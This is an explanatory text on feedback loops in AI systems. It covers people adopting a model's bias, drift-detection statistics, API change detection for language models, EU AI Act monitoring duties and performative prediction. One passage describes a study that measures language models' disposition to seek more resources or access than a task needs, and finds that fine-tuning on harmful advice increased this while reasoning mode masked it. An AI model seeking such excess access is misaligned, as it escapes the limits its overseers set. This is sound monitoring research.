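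The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, so favouring the more common answer improved its accuracy, as with the photos of nurses and doctors in Taori and Hashimoto's example. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the model on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added, and its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

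Next, 50 new participants did the task. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, they chose it in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than just copying its answers.

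The bias did not grow in the same way when people took the model's place. Participants who studied earlier participants' answers then chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another group saw those participants' answers and did not change significantly from their baseline. The researchers also ran versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

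| Actual source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Chose "more sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Model | Another person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant rise; average across all blocks 51.5% |

The label had the larger effect on whether people immediately changed an answer. Both the label and the model's more strongly biased answers contributed to what people learned over time.

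In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6, so they picked up only about a twelfth of its bias. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal.

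Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After briefly viewing these pictures, participants picked a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase.

The researchers repeated the dot and image experiments with new participants and found the effects again, though this was the same team using similar tasks. They measured the effects within a single session and say it is still unknown how long the bias lasts. It may fade without a biased partner. The first group chose "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block and 51.9% in later ones, although nobody corrected them.

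### Following a biased hiring model

Many companies have a person review an AI's recommendation before rejecting a job applicant. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether this review removes the AI's bias in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). In their University of Washington experiment, 528 online participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each choice. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

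The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to simulate different levels of bias. The moderate level matched the preferences they had measured in three real language models. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose either one or two white candidates, so the researchers measured how often white candidates were the majority of those chosen. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

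| Recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' estimated probability of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

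With moderate bias, participants followed the AI, and their rate did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly but still followed it about 90% of the time. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". For high-status jobs, participants showed little resistance even to a model that recommended only one racial group.

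Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them largely resisted a severe bias when it matched common racial stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs. Their choices changed by an average of 4%. When the bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3%. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical in some comparisons, but none was statistically significant by itself.

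The design probably made people easier to influence. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to worse choices, and it gave participants a quick way to break a tie. Most had little or no hiring experience, and nobody's job was at stake. The experiment can't show whether participants learned the bias, because the round without recommendations always came first. They may have gone back to their usual choices as soon as the recommendations stopped.

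Wilson and colleagues describe the closest earlier study, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people judged German and Turkish candidates. Participants relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias. This supports the idea that recognising a bias helps, but it doesn't replicate the main result.

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed gender bias in 58,765 candidate searches over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters saw a list of AI-recommended candidates and could use it or go straight to their own search. The lists recruiters made alone were fairer than the AI's, and the lists they made after reviewing the AI's suggestions were the fairest.

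Recruiters at Jobindex chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas the American participants saw names and memberships that signalled race. The two studies are compatible, because human review may work better when reviewers are experienced, can search beyond the AI's list, and don't see the characteristic in question.

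Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which presents the American experiment, argues that rules requiring a person in the process don't adequately address this influence. The Danish results suggest that the details of the review also matter.

### From separate links to a complete loop

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that the hiring result "closes a vicious loop" because biased decisions become data for the next model. That could happen, but the hiring experiment doesn't show it, because the recommendations followed a script and nobody trained a model on the participants' choices.

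The studies that follow a recommender loop through many rounds of ranking, clicks and retraining are all simulations. Experiments with people have tested individual links in the loop. They show clearly that feeds change what people see and do, and that people can adopt a model's bias in quick judgements or follow it in a hiring task. The evidence on whether feeds change political views is mixed.

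Glickman and Sharot came closest to a complete loop, since their data went from people to a model and then to new people. The bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the model and an average of 6.3 in the last group, about twice that of the first. If a second model learned from the last group and the bias doubled again, the next group's bias would be about 13 points. But the researchers didn't train a second model, and a developer's data would normally include many people who had never used the first one.

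Jobindex already uses such a loop daily. Candidates tell the company whether a suggested job suits them, and the company trains its recommendation model on their answers. Kaya and Bogers compared the AI with recruiters but did not compare successive versions of the model, so their results don't show whether retraining increased or reduced the model's gender bias.

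## Detecting drift in data, accuracy and fairness

A developer has to measure successive versions of a hiring model in the same way and compare the results to find out whether it has become more biased. Drift detection makes such comparisons continuously for a model's inputs, accuracy and treatment of different groups. It works over weeks or months, whereas alarms on an agent's actions have to come within minutes. Many of the changes it finds are harmless, and some errors caused by feedback loops don't show up in the data it examines.

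### Three kinds of drift

The first kind of drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*). Suppose Ana's lender starts advertising to students, and the average age of applicants falls from 41 to 29. If students repay as often as other applicants with the same income and credit history, the model may work as well as before.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, written P(*y*|*x*), is usually more serious than a change in the inputs alone. Researchers often call the first real drift and the second virtual drift. In a recession, for example, real drift can occur when loan applications look the same as last year's but more of the applicants default.

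The model's own behaviour can also change after retraining, an update or a fault in the computers that run it, so that the same input gets a different output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

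An operator can detect input drift from the inputs alone, but needs outcomes to detect real drift. A change in behaviour is easiest to detect with a fixed set of test inputs.

### Comparing two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature, such as credit scores, in two samples. For every score *x*, it takes the share of applicants at or below that score in each sample, *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*), and finds the largest gap:

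*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Suppose 30% of last year's applicants scored 600 or below, compared with 42% of this month's, and the gap is smaller at every other score. The largest gap, *D*, is then 0.12. With 200 applicants in each sample, *D* would have to exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level, so the gap could be due to chance. With 500 in each, the threshold is about 0.086, so the gap is significant.

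The population stability index (PSI), common in banking, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin now, *p*, with the share in the reference sample, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

If a lender's applicants were split 50/50 between two regions and are now split 60/40, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. This is below the customary warning level of 0.1, which the index would reach only at a split of about 66/34.

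The PSI formula doesn't include the number of applicants. A 60/40 split gives a PSI of 0.04 whether there are 20 applicants, when it could easily be chance, or 10,000, when it almost certainly reflects a real change. Small samples also inflate the index. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* for *n* new records, or 0.18 for 50 records. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) compared language models' brand recommendations in the early and late halves of a 36-minute run, with five answers in each half. KS tests found no significant change in any of 15 combinations of prompt and model, yet the median PSI was 0.63.

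Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts. An embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A function *k* then scores the similarity of any two lists, and

MMD² = average *k* within sample 1 + average *k* within sample 2 − 2 × average *k* between the samples

Suppose customers' messages in May have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, June's have 0.62, and the average similarity between the two months is 0.55. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the operator randomly shuffles the messages between the two months many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the *p*-value is about 0.01.

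### False alarms from repeated tests

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared five tests on income records with 14 features. In one experiment, each of 30 daily batches came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm for four of the tests. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

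| Test | 50 records a day | 100 records a day | 200 records a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI (threshold 0.2) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days and adversarial validation on up to 46%, while MMD almost never did. MMD compares whole records, so the other 13 features probably masked the change in age.

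False alarms accumulate across features, as they do across an agent's signals. Testing each of 14 independent features daily at the 5% level would wrongly flag at least one on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but misses more small changes. Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the published tables show identical counts with and without it. Even a single 5% test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and the KS and MMD counts are well below that, so the tests may not have run at the stated level.

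A Bonferroni correction across features doesn't account for repeating the tests every day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. One remedy is to have the monitor start with an imaginary $1 and bet on each new batch that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. It raises an alarm if the $1 grows to $20, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever happening if the data haven't changed. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a detector of this type raised no false alarms on its test data but took 20% longer to detect real changes.

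### Sequential detection

A comparison of two samples can overlook a small change that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement, *μ*₀ is its normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. Suppose a lender checks 100 loans a month, normally finds 5 defaults, and sets *k* = 1 and *h* = 5.

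| Month | Defaults | Added to the sum | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

A single month with eight defaults is weak evidence that the true default rate has risen above 5%, because even at 5% the lender would see eight or more defaults in about one month in eight. Several high months close together are better evidence.

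If the true rate rose to 7%, this monitor would take about five months to raise an alarm. If the rate stayed at 5%, it would raise a false alarm about every four years. Doubling *h* to 10 would double the delay to about ten months but reduce false alarms to about one every 30 years. The better setting depends on the cost of five more months of bad loans compared with the cost of investigating a false alarm.

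CUSUM needs a known normal level. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, instead keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the two averages differ by more than a limit *ε*, it discards the older part. In the basic version, with *n*₀ older results, *n*₁ newer ones and *n* in total,

*ε* = √((1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/*δ*) / 2)

where *δ* sets the tolerance for false alarms. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 25%, and *δ* is 0.05. With 300 older results and 100 newer ones, *ε* is 0.26, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. With 3,000 and 1,000, *ε* is 0.09, and it discards the older results. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

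### Comparing the detectors

No drift detector is best in every situation. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (2026) tested several detectors on data from connected devices. On one dataset, ADWIN missed 56% of the changes and raised 190 false alarms. SCSD missed 2% and raised 1,650 false alarms, while STUDD missed 96% and raised 30.

Rankings also depend on how researchers run the tests. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) reproduced several earlier evaluations and found that the evaluations used different underlying models, procedures and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. *What Changed?* deals with part of this problem by adjusting each detector until it raises no false alarms on unchanged data before measuring how well it detects drift.

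An alarm can also be correct but unimportant. A KS test would detect the arrival of student applicants, whether or not the model is less accurate for them. Before retraining, the lender could check the model's errors on a few hundred students with known outcomes. If the errors are no worse, the lender needs to update only the reference sample.

### Late outcomes and small groups

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. The first loans to finish are mostly defaults, because a loan can default in its third month but takes years to repay in full. Counting only finished loans therefore overstates the default rate at first. It is fairer to compare loans at the same age, for example by the share of loans issued each month that were in arrears 90 days later.

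When the outcomes of a model's decisions are missing, operators estimate its performance indirectly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, lists methods based on the model's own uncertainty, on a second model, or on learning to predict performance. These can work when unfamiliar inputs cause the errors, but they are less useful in a recession, when applications can look familiar and the model can remain as confident as before even if it makes more errors.

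Averages can hide a decline in one group. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B. If accuracy rises from 91% to 92% for A and falls from 86% to 82% for B, overall accuracy stays at 90%. In the first round of Proskurina and colleagues' biography experiment, bias rose while general test scores hardly changed, which is another reason to monitor fairness separately.

For each group, a lender can track the approval rate, the default rate among approved applicants, and the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses. It can calculate the approval rate immediately, but it has to wait for loan outcomes to calculate the default rate. The share of creditworthy applicants refused is the most direct measure of unfair refusals, but the lender never learns whether most of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

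Drift takes longer to detect in small groups. If a group has 40 applicants a month and a normal approval rate of 60%, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a lasting fall of 5 points, the lender needs about 750 decisions, or 19 months of data. It could combine similar groups to detect a fall sooner, but that could hide a problem affecting only one of them.

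*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off for a hospital model that predicts whether patients will need readmission within 30 days. The hospital could monitor average accuracy, accuracy in each predefined group, or whether the model is overconfident for any group at all. The stricter criteria are more sensitive to change. But separate standards for each group need more data, which may delay the model's release, and correcting for the extra tests weakens each one. The strictest criterion may also raise an alarm only because the model was never accurate for some very small group.

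### Fixed prompts for language models

Companies often rent a language model through an API, and the provider can change the model without telling them. To detect such changes, a company can regularly send the model the same prompts and compare the answers. An unchanged model also gives varying answers, so the test has to find a difference larger than this ordinary variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on two models.

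Some APIs return the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token, and averages these log probabilities over several requests. It then compares the averages from two periods and uses shuffling to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

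The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models and compared three tests. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The cost is for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
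| MMD on 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Over more than four months, the researchers used the method on 189 commercial endpoints, each one model at one provider, and found 37 suspected changes. None of the four providers they contacted would confirm the details, so some of these may be false alarms. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

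The team's 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, so that the first token of the answer varies even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts. The probability of all five doing this by chance is about 0.1%. In 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

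These methods can detect a single step of further training, but they can't show whether the change matters. An operator has to test the behaviour it cares about to find that out. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. Each question had six wordings, and another language model classified the answers.

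Kaplan first compared pairs of samples from the same model, which typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan then trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and measured how much their share of acceptable answers differed from that of a version trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice in training | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
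|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps hid nearly all of the change up to 75%. An operator who tested the model with reasoning on and then turned it off to save money would get a much worse model than the test suggested. In an earlier trial covering seven traits, the overall score also stayed the same although individual traits changed. Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so ordinary updates may have smaller effects.

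### How a feedback loop hides errors

All these tests depend on the data the operator gives them. Ana's lender, for example, can't see its model's error in estimating 74% for a group whose true repayment rate is 84%. Suppose this group, B, makes up 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the model correctly estimates 90% for the other 800, group A. With its 80% threshold, the lender approves everyone in A and nobody in B, and 720 of its 800 borrowers repay, which is the 90% the model predicted.

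A CUSUM on defaults will stay near zero, and ADWIN will find no old data to discard. Each retraining adds more records that agree with the model, which makes its error look correct. The gap in approval rates is obvious, but it isn't growing, and the lender may defend it by pointing to the model's excellent record.

To find the error, the lender needs repayment data on applicants the model would reject. It could collect this data by approving a random sample of them. With about 140 such loans to group B, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that the repayment rate is 84% rather than 74%. About 22 of these borrowers would default. The sample has to be random because loan officers would probably pick the most promising applicants, and a high repayment rate might then be due only to their selection.

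Other lenders' records can serve as an independent source, but if those lenders approved only the safest members of group B, the records would make the group look safer than it is.

A prediction can also change the outcome it is later compared with. In Feng and colleagues' hospital example, doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. Suppose 100 such patients would each have a 60% risk of readmission without a follow-up, and 80 of them get one that halves the risk. About 36 return to hospital instead of 60, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Its low-risk predictions can look too accurate, because doctors tend to leave the safer patients without a follow-up. A monitor that doesn't account for this may raise false alarms or miss a real decline.

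The effect runs the other way with Ana's loan, where a higher interest rate can help cause the default that the model predicted. Comparing borrowers at high and low rates wouldn't show how much the rate contributed, because the lender gave the high rate to people it already considered risky. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If outcomes occur at rates *α*₀ and *α*₁ in the two groups, they estimate the minimum number of people in each group, at the 5% level, as

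*N* = 3.841 × (2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²) / (2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²)

If the higher interest rate raised defaults from 10% to 14%, *N* would be about 507. With that many people, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many. If defaults rose only from 10% to 11%, *N* would be about 7,200. A small effect could therefore go undetected for years while still affecting every retraining. The formula also assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally. Finally, assigning interest rates or medical treatment at random may be unethical.

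Monitoring doesn't always require randomisation. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM for hospital models that uses only patients who received standard care. The method works if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, or if the bias in those choices stays constant over time. It also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately, and it is less sensitive when doctors treat most of the patients for whom the model has become inaccurate. This kind of adjustment can't help Ana's lender with group B, because the lender has no loans to that group.

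The reference sample also has to stay fixed. If a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups grows by 10% each quarter, the first increase is only half a point. Comparing each quarter with the previous one would probably miss this, but comparing it with the original sample would show the accumulated increase.

### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document monitoring after release, in proportion to the technology and its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including the Article 15 duty to limit biased feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interactions with other AI systems.

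The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Banks that already follow EU rules on internal governance can build the monitoring of credit-scoring systems into their existing procedures if those procedures give equivalent protection.

The article doesn't specify a drift test, threshold or measure of fairness, and it doesn't require a randomised or independent sample. A lender could therefore analyse its approved loans carefully and still miss the error in group B. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities, so the provider of a predictive policing system may lack the patrol records it needs to detect a feedback loop.

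Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements start only in December 2027 or August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect, because the requirements providers are supposed to check don't yet apply.

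Monitoring fairness by group also requires knowing who belongs to each group, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. A new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers and deployers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

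## Correcting feedback loops

Developers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. If the model itself caused the drift, repeated retraining may gradually stabilize the model or may make the problem worse. Even a stable model can be unfair, and correcting it usually requires data that its own decisions didn't influence.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a higher interest rate helps cause the default that a bank expected. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that people generate while that model is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that fit the latest data best:

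*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

The loss is a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, *ε*:** how far the data move when the settings change by one unit.
- **Strong convexity, *γ*:** how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
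- **Smoothness, *β*:** the most that the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

Suppose a lender predicts one default rate, *θ*, for all its borrowers and sets its interest rate accordingly. Without any effect from the prediction, 6% would default, and each percentage point in the prediction adds *ε* points to the actual rate. If the loss is the squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so retraining converges when *ε* is below 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the latest default rate:

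*θ*ₜ₊₁ = 6% + *ε* × *θ*ₜ

| Retrainings | Prediction with *ε* = 0.4 | Prediction with *ε* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 32.2% |
| 7 | 10.0% | 99.0% |

With *ε* = 0.4, the prediction settles at 10%, and 10% of borrowers default. With *ε* = 1.2, the lender raises its interest rate after every bad year until nearly everyone defaults.

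Retraining can also make a model alternate between wrong predictions forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, and if it predicts a clear road, they fill it. An app that retrains daily on the previous day's traffic will be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which moving the prediction slightly across a threshold reverses the outcome.

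*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because many organisations act on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold. Ana's lender does this with its 80% cutoff, so the convergence theorem may not apply to it, though retraining could still settle.

### Weakening the feedback

Retraining converges more easily when the model doesn't influence some of the data. If such data always make up at least a share *α* of the total, the condition becomes (1 − *α*)*ε* < *γ*/*β*, according to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026). Suppose half of the lender's loans have a fixed interest rate and a 10% default rate, while *ε* is 1.2 for the rest. Retraining now settles at a prediction of 20%. That matches the overall default rate, but 10% of the fixed-rate borrowers default and 30% of the others do, so the prediction is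 wrong for both groups.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when feedback is strong. With a penalty of strength *δ*, the lender's update becomes

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = (6% + *ε* × *θ*ₜ) / (1 + *δ*)

and it converges if *ε* is below 1 + *δ*. With *ε* = 1.2 and *δ* = 1, the prediction settles at 7.5%, but 15% of borrowers default. No penalty could fix this, because at this strength of feedback every prediction below 100% is too low. The lender would have to weaken the feedback itself, for example by making its interest rate depend less on the prediction.

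Hardt acknowledges that such retraining preserves the ranking of the options, but not their absolute values. The ranking may be enough for a video site. Hardt argues that even if clicks depend 90% on a video's position and 10% on its quality, retraining will eventually rank videos by quality. However, this requires feedback to be equally strong for every video. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, with no penalty, gives a video of quality *s* a final score of *s*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the strength of its feedback. A video with quality 1.0 and feedback 0.2 scores 1.25, while a worse video with quality 0.8 and feedback 0.6 scores 2.0 because prominence helps it more.

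Hardt also shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. In the first column of the lender's table, the prediction rises by 2.4 points and then by 0.96. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.4, which is *ε*, so the lender can calculate the stable prediction directly as 6%/(1 − 0.4) = 10%. If a recession began between the two retrainings, the ratio would no longer isolate the model's effect.

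### Stable models that are unfair or harmful

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give a simple example of a stable but unfair model. 70% of a service's users want the value 1 and 30% want 0, and the service offers everyone the average. The average suits the majority better, so the minority's share shrinks, which moves the average further towards 1. If the service adjusts to its current users each round, the minority falls from 30% to 0.2% in five rounds and then disappears. The final model has no errors because the minority users, whom it served badly, have left.

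The other example concerns applicants who can improve their scores without becoming better qualified. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone with a true score of at least 0.5 is qualified. Group A can inflate its scores much more than group B, so retraining raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.625. At that cutoff, the model is right about everyone in group A but only 88% of group B. Nearly all the errors are rejections of qualified people, and the model rejects almost a quarter of the qualified people in group B.

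Standard fairness methods, such as penalising the difference in error between groups or giving more weight to the group with more errors, can stop retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues propose other methods and prove that, under certain conditions, these reduce unfairness without disrupting convergence.

In medicine, a harmful model can look better after deployment than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model predicts are most likely to survive six months. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones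 survived six months. Without it, survival falls to 30% for fast-growing tumours and stays at 70% for slow-growing ones. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because withholding treatment has caused deaths that the model predicted.

A model's accuracy can fall because its predictions helped, as when follow-up appointments prevent the readmissions that a hospital's model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment, the model is useless for treatment decisions because it hasn't changed any outcomes.

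Retraining may not reveal the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies ECMO (treatment with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood) to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of them receive the treatment.

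### Learning only from accepted applicants

The convergence theorem assumes that developers see everyone's outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go when developers see outcomes only for the people they accept. In one example, which can represent a lender, every applicant would repay. The lender uses a very simple model that can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's, and the model starts with a slight preference for a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The lender accepts only that group, sees that everyone in it repays, and retrains the model. The preference grows to the maximum allowed, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%. This happens even though the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

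Their remedy is to use what the lender knows about the people it refuses, even if that is only a range. Suppose it can be confident that between 60% and 90% of them would repay. For each refused applicant, the training method assumes roughly whichever rate in that range is worst for the model under consideration. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of this training differs from training on complete data by at most an amount proportional to

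share of applicants refused × average width of the range

If the lender refuses 20% of applicants, this product is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, compared with 0.2 if the lender knows nothing about them. In the researchers' lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training with everyone's outcomes. The method's guarantee depends on the range being correct, so the lender still needs some evidence about refused applicants.

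### Inverse-propensity weighting

If the operator knows how likely each outcome was to be recorded, it can correct for uneven recording. Suppose police make 90% of their visits to area A and find nine incidents, and make 10% to area B and find one. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each count by the share of visits, which gives 9/0.9 = 10 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B. Ensign and colleagues' policing filter makes a similar correction by discarding records instead of weighting them.

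Recommender systems use the same method to estimate how a new system would perform from an old system's records. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the formula:

estimated clicks per recommendation = (1/*n*) × Σ (*π*/*b*) × *r*

For each of *n* past recommendations, *r* is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, *b* is the probability that the old system would show that item to that user, and *π* is the probability that the new one would. If the old system showed a documentary 5% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each click on it counts ten times.

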